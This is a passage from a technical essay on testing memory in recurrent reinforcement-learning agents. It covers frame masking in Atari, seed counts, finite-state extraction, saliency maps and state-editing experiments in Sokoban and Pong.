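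The result may not carry over directly to Atari. Atari scores do not usually shrink with every step, and the time limit is far away for most of a game. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its value, so a limit of 27,000 steps barely affects the agent's estimates until near the end. Games with a fixed duration, such as Boxing and Ice Hockey, show the remaining time on the screen.

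A clock could be even more useful in Atari in another respect, because without sticky actions it is the only memory that an agent playing like the Brute needs. Counting steps would also help an agent when enemies appear on a fixed schedule. To test for this, an experimenter could replace a trained agent's recurrent state with one from the same step of another game. The new state would contain the same timing information but different scenes. If the score held steady after this swap but fell when the state was cleared, the agent would probably be using its memory largely as a clock.

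### How small errors become large losses

The size of a drop is a poor guide to how much an agent relies on the past, because mistakes accumulate over a game. If a Breakout agent misses 1 ball in 100, it returns 99 on average before each miss. If a mask makes it miss 2 in 100, the average falls to 49. Assuming every returned ball earns about the same, the score roughly halves, even though the mask changed the outcome for only 1 ball in 100.

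The same change would lower the score much less in Pong. If the agent has to return ten balls to win each point, its average result falls from about 21–2 to about 21–5. An experimenter comparing the two games would find a 50 per cent drop in one and a loss of about 2.5 points, out of a possible range of 42, in the other, even though the agent depends on the hidden frame equally in both.

A standard identity shows where the lost points come from. Let $w_t$ be the complete record of the game up to step $t$. Let $V^\pi(w_t)$ be the score that the unaltered agent would still earn from there, and $Q^\pi(w_t, a_t)$ the score it would earn after first taking the masked agent's action $a_t$. Without discounting,

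$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^I) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^I}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^\pi(w_t) - Q^\pi(w_t, a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each term is the number of points lost through one action, and the average is over games that the masked agent plays. After a few mistakes, the masked agent may be in positions that the normal agent rarely reaches, where even slight errors lose many points. A large total can therefore come from many small losses or a few large ones.

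Return dependence concerns the score, and long-term effects are part of the score, so including them is not a flaw if the question is how much the mask lowers the score in a particular game. But this doesn't justify using the drop to rank frames, games or agents by how strongly they depend on the past.

An experimenter can separate immediate losses from accumulated ones by masking a single step and then letting the agent play on normally. Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish a local measure, which hides information in one state, from a global measure, which hides it in every state. In their later framework, they use the local measure to explain the expected return from a given state. In Atari, paired runs from many saved points, with and without a one-step mask, would show which moments account for the drop in score.

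### How many agents and games are enough

Atari scores vary so much that a few games can easily give the wrong result. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, and recorded 100 games per agent. In Breakout, the scores of their PPO agents covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. In Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with another algorithm fell into two clusters. The mean of 2,425 lay between them, and few games ended with a score near it.

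If the standard error for Breakout comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of single-game scores is about 100 points. Kapturowski and colleagues used ten games in Ms. Pac-Man. With ten Breakout games per average, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 45 points, more than a fifth of the mean score. Shi and colleagues don't state in their main text how many episodes or training seeds they used for the masking scores. Their largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of schemes with similar scores could be.

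A claim about a type of agent requires testing agents from several training runs, because agents trained in the same way may learn to use their frames differently. A thousand games with one agent can establish how a mask affects that agent, but not how it affects others.

Reveron-Fonseca calculated how many runs the comparison between the LSTM and the small memoryless network would need. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$, the number of seeds is approximately

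$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the measured gap from seed to seed. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many seeds. With one evaluation per run, a gap of 20 percentage points needed 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points needed 11 and a gap of 5 points needed 43. Evaluating each run three times reduced the last figure only to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between the trained agents.

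These figures apply to one small task. A masking test could need fewer seeds because it compares each agent with itself, but the wide spread of Atari scores could raise the number of seeds again.

Yes-or-no verdicts are much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate had passed a threshold in two consecutive evaluations. About 76 per cent of the variation in this verdict between LSTM runs was evaluation noise, and replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds. Sorting masks by whether they make an agent collapse has a similar problem when a score is near the boundary.

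Testing many masks adds a further bias. Clary and colleagues warn that the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. The largest drop among sixteen masks is probably an overestimate for the same reason, so researchers should measure it again on new games.

### Controls for a convincing Atari test

A convincing test could start with ten agents per game, each trained from a different seed, with sticky actions in both training and testing. The table lists the comparisons that would address the main alternative explanations.

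| Comparison | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| All 16 combinations of masked frames, with the recurrent state intact and cleared | Another frame or the recurrent state replaces the hidden information |
| Black masks and realistic frames showing a different past | The agent is reacting to the black regions |
| Masks of the same size over background only | Any black region would lower the score |
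| A complete four-frame stack that arrives late | The agent is reacting too slowly |
| A recurrent state from the same step of another game | The agent uses its memory as a clock |
| New agents without memory, with and without a step counter | Knowing the time is enough to play well |
| A mask for one step, followed by normal play | Small errors accumulate into a large loss |

The first comparison has 32 conditions, and each of the ten agents plays 100 games in each condition, for a total of 32,000 games. If a game lasts 2,000 steps, that is 64 million steps, slightly more than the 50 million that Dann and colleagues used to train a single DQN agent. Most of the computation would go into training the ten agents.

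Before looking at the scores, the researchers should choose one main comparison and the smallest effect that would matter. For a recurrent agent with a frame stack, a good choice is to test whether clearing the recurrent state lowers the score more when the older frames are masked than when they are visible. If it does, and replacing the state with one from the same step of another game doesn't prevent the loss in most of the ten agents, the agents are probably using information about past scenes.

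## From dependence on the past to an explanation of memory

Even a test with all of those controls would leave much about an agent's memory unexplained. It helps to separate three questions: how far back the memory reaches, what it stores, and how the agent uses the stored content to select actions.

Suppose the ball in Pong disappears for five steps before it reaches the paddle. One agent stores the ball's last position and velocity and works out the landing point as the ball arrives. Another works out the landing point immediately and stores only that. Both need the last two frames that showed the ball, so shortening their history would lower both scores at the same history length, even though they store different things. A third agent might also store the landing point but wait until the last moment to move.

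Score tests mainly show how far back an agent's memory reaches. Shortening R2D2's history in Ms. Pac-Man showed that older inputs helped the agent score, but not what the LSTM had kept from them. Recall density also concerns the age of the information. Reveron-Fonseca's clock probe examined content and recovered the step number from an LSTM's state, but finding a quantity in a network's state does not show that the network uses it to choose actions.

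### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

One way to study what an agent's memory contains is to reduce it to a set of states small enough to list. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts recurrent Atari policies into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of memory states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of current state and observation symbol.

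They started with A3C agents that had a 32-unit GRU and received one frame at a time. They recorded the recurrent states and image features during play, then trained two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. One handled the recurrent state and the other the image features. Each unit in the compressed layer had to take the value −1, 0 or 1. An ordinary $\tanh$ unit passes through zero too steeply to settle there easily, so they used

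$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which has a slope of $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$ at zero.

They then inserted both autoencoders into the network, so that all its observations and memory passed through these discrete codes. If the score fell, they trained the altered network to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Finally, they ran the network in the game, recorded every transition between codes, and merged states wherever a smaller machine could reproduce the same behaviour.

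They checked the method on three artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the current observation was enough. In another, the observations were useless and the agent had to count steps. The third required both observations and memory. Eleven of the twelve conversions produced the smallest possible machine.

The table shows results for six Atari games. The ranges cover four sizes of compressed layer, and the last two columns describe the machines after merging.

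| Game | Original score | After insertion | After further training | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | Not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | Not needed | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

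### Three kinds of memory use

Koul and colleagues found that the Pong policy needed no memory. Its smallest machine had three states only because a Moore machine needs a separate state for each action. The observation alone determined the next state.

The Bowling and Freeway policies were open-loop, meaning they played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the screen. In Bowling, the machine went through an opening sequence and then repeated a loop. Its smallest version had 24 states, so this behaviour requires at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits of memory. The Freeway policy always moved up, so it needed neither the screen nor memory. It scored 21, compared with 30.3 for DQN.

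In Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, the machines used both memory and observations. The evidence is weaker for the first two, because the converted policies lost about half the score in Breakout and 21 to 43 per cent in Space Invaders. In Breakout, the original agent pressed the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the converted policy did not, because compressing the network had removed this rarely needed but essential response.

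All six games were deterministic, which matters most for the Pong result. Before merging, the Pong machines had 373 to 383 states and 371 to 374 observation symbols, so most symbols probably occurred with only one state. Memory can appear in the transition table only if the same symbol follows different states and leads to different actions, which may rarely have happened. Single frames are therefore enough to reproduce this particular sequence of play, but the agent may still have used its GRU.

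### Removing the observations instead

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states made the machines hard to interpret, because it grouped scenes that look quite different to a person. They worked with the unmerged machines and searched for decision points, states where different observations lead to different next states.

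They then tested whether each decision mattered. At every decision point, they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score held up, they made the removal permanent.

In all seven deterministic Atari games the team tried, this removed every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. A Ms. Pac-Man machine gained 20 points. They got the same result with policies that used a GRU instead of the LSTM and were trained with R2D2's algorithm, although these policies scored far higher in several games.

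One Pong machine had a decision point that it reached once per rally. Its choice there depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position, which arose because the ball starts from slightly different places in odd and even rounds. Either branch won the point. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number. A saliency map would highlight the thermometer, even though reading it doesn't help the driver.

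Another of their Pong machines had no decision points even before pruning, so it played from memory alone. When they merged its states, they got a three-state machine in which every state branched on the observation, much like the one Koul and colleagues had described as needing no memory. The same play can therefore look like pure memory or pure reaction to the screen. In a deterministic game, either the current frame or the number of steps so far can be enough to identify the agent's place in the sequence and choose the next action. Neither machine shows which of the two the original network relied on.

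Any deterministic policy in a deterministic game produces one fixed list of actions, so a machine that ignores the screen can always match its score. This also makes the pruning result less surprising. Pruning left many more decision points in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task with random variation, where 184 remained in one machine and 230 in another.

Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with added randomness, where machines from different episodes shared few states. They suggest that the method may be inadequate there, or that the policies may store many fixed action patterns and select the nearest match. This question is unresolved, so the three kinds of memory use found in deterministic play may not hold with sticky actions.

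*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classifies both methods as surrogate models, which are interpretable policies that imitate the original policy. This seems right for machines that have been trained further, merged or pruned. Researchers can use these machines to form hypotheses about how an agent uses its memory, but they still have to test those hypotheses on the agent itself.

### What saliency maps can show about time

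Saliency maps leave the original network unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring patches of the current frame, and a series of these maps shows when part of the screen starts to affect the agent's policy or value estimate. Their Breakout agent scored highly by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Within 20 frames, its value estimate became sensitive to the far left of the wall and stayed that way for the next 70. In Space Invaders, the policy became sensitive to one alien before the agent shot it.

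The maps cannot show whether the LSTM stored a chosen target or a plan to dig the tunnel, because the blur does not change the recurrent state. The agent could instead be responding afresh to each frame, since a half-finished tunnel stays visible.

The same method could be applied to older frames. Let $o_{1:t}^{(k,i,j)}$ be the sequence of frames with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$ of frame $k$, and let $\pi_u$ be the policy's outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. The effect of the blur on the action at step $t$ is then

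$$S(t,k,i,j) = \tfrac12\big\|\pi_u(o_{1:t}) - \pi_u(o_{1:t}^{(k,i,j)})\big\|^2.$$

Greydanus and colleagues used only $k = t$. With smaller values of $k$, the map would show which parts of an old frame still affect the current action, but not what the agent had stored. A bright spot over the ball in the frame from five steps earlier could mean that the agent stored the ball's position, its direction or its landing point.

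They also tested their maps in a case where they knew what the maps should show. They added hint pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most likely action, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups. A similar test for memory could show the hint several frames before the agent needs it and check whether a map with the right $k$ highlights it.

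### Testing explanations by changing the game

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers use such maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on a highlighted region, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with a further experiment. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

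The paper recommends stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. An experimenter can then change the object in the game and test whether the claim holds. The team did this in three case studies with feedforward agents.

The first concerned tunnels in Breakout. If a highlighted tunnel means that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the experimenter moves it sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

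The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of play. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. Changes in saliency therefore gave almost no information about changes in reward.

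In the third, also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this, nor did moving the enemies closer or further away. The paper concludes that saliency maps alone cannot establish a causal link between objects in the game and an agent's behaviour.

The Amidar score test is the most convincing of the three because it measured reward. The Breakout test measured only how the saliency map changed. An agent could aim at the moved tunnel while its saliency map changed for some other reason, so a better test would also have recorded where the agent sent the ball.

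### Whether the criticism covers recurrent agents

Shi and colleagues' objection that this method fails for recurrent agents is too broad. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* states that parts of the approach carry over to recurrent agents, but that repeated interventions would not work well because such agents can memorise. If an experimenter moves the bricks in Breakout several times during one game, the recurrent state will contain traces of every earlier arrangement. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the recurrent state along with the game and restoring both before each change.

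A single change can still conflict with what the agent remembers, unless the experimenter also runs the agent through a history with the bricks already in their new place. This correction is unnecessary for the frozen score in Amidar if the score stays frozen for the whole game, because every frame the agent has seen then shows the same score.

Their complaint that the paper judges maps by human expectations is stronger for the Breakout test, which assumes that the agent treats a tunnel on the left and a tunnel on the right as the same thing. An agent may have learned a separate response to each, and the map could accurately show that. But the paper was testing people's explanations of the maps, and "the agent aims at tunnels" is a poor explanation if the agent has no general concept of a tunnel, even if every map is accurate. The complaint also doesn't apply to the Amidar score test, which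 measured reward.

### Changing one stored item

The same reasoning applies to memory. To explain how an agent uses a stored item, an experimenter should predict how changing only that item will affect the agent's behaviour, then make the change and check the prediction in play. Almost any disturbance of the state can change an action, so without a prediction, any change in behaviour could count as a success. The check in play is needed to see whether the edit's effect lasts beyond one action.

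Park and colleagues swapped the whole recurrent state of a robot controller. This kind of swap shows that the state's content matters, but not which part of it matters. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) also predicts how a swap should change behavior. The study gave robot policies the stored history of an episode with the opposite target and left their current input unchanged. The robots then went for the target in the borrowed history, which was wrong for their own episode. As a control, the researchers replaced the history with the robot's own to test the effect of the replacement procedure itself. They also found that the next action can be an unreliable guide, because a robot may commit to a target only later.

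Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed single items in the game rather than in the memory. They used a PPO agent without memory in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They predicted that the agent's value estimate would be highest when both the pickaxe and the diamond were present, and this was true in 95.6 per cent of the states they tested.

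They also found that the agent could track its progress without a memory. Its value estimate fell as it collected items, since fewer rewards remained. For 89.1 per cent of the pairs they tried, giving it a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes. The inventory served as an external record of the past, like the position along the wall in Déletang and colleagues' T-maze. These tests measured value estimates, so they do not show whether the agent would have acted differently.

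### Plans in the recurrent state of Sokoban agents

The most complete tests of this kind in a recurrent game-playing agent use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with three LSTM layers arranged as grids, so each square of the board has its own set of numbers in the recurrent state. The layers update three times before every move.

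The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board, so the recurrent state contained information about future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the picture.

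They then edited the state. If $g_{x,y}$ is the part of the LSTM's memory cell for square $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ is the direction in that memory that the probe associates with outcome $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers designed levels that could be solved by a short route or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They marked squares on the short route as never used and pointed the first square of the long route in the right direction. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

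| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe edit (%) | Agent's route, random edit (%) | Box's route, probe edit (%) | Box's route, random edit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is much stronger evidence about what the memory contains than a drop in score, because the agent did the specific thing the researchers had predicted and still solved the puzzle. A control is necessary, since the random edits sent the agent down the long route in roughly 30 per cent of the route levels. One limitation is that the researchers repeated the edit to the short route at every step. A single edit that lasted would show more directly that the network keeps the plan from one move to the next.

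In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this persistence in a similar network. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and they identified 59 that represent future paths. They removed what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps and recalculated their values from the previous observation alone. This cut the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

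Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything it has seen. It still did much worse without the contents of its recurrent state, because it had stored a plan there. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that such an agent sometimes delays irreversible moves while the network refines its plan. Clearing an Atari agent's state could likewise lower its score by destroying unfinished calculations, even if everything the state contained about past scenes was also in the current input.

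Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. Edits to the agent channels succeeded in 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on probes. They conclude that probes partly rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore read an item accurately and still be a poor guide to where the network stores the version it uses.

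Their study goes furthest in explaining how a network uses stored content to select actions. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Others suppress the weaker of two competing paths. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one set of channels stores the later move until the first box has passed, and then transfers it to the channels that control the next action. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

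### A similar test in Atari

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have edited a single stored item in a recurrent Atari agent and checked whether its play changed as predicted. Flickering Pong would be a good place to try this, because Hausknecht and Stone's LSTM agent learned to play it with half the frames blank and so must carry some information about the ball from one visible frame to the next.

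An experimenter could train a probe to read the ball's vertical direction from the LSTM's state, then reverse that direction in the state while the screen is blank. Suppose the ball is 20 pixels from the paddle's column and moves 4 pixels towards it and 2 pixels up at each step. It will arrive in five steps, 10 pixels higher than it is now. If the agent uses the edited direction, its paddle should go to a point 10 pixels below the ball's current height, 20 pixels from where the ball will arrive. The screen would have to stay blank for all five steps so that the agent cannot correct the error. In training, any five consecutive frames were all blank with probability 1/32, so the agent has met such gaps before.

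Neither random edits of the same size nor an edit to the opponent's stored position should move the paddle to the predicted point. Making the edit at different times would also help show what the agent stores. If it keeps the ball's velocity until the ball arrives, reversing the stored direction late in the gap should still move the paddle. If it has already computed the landing point and stored only that, the same edit should have no effect, and the experimenter would have to change the stored landing point instead.
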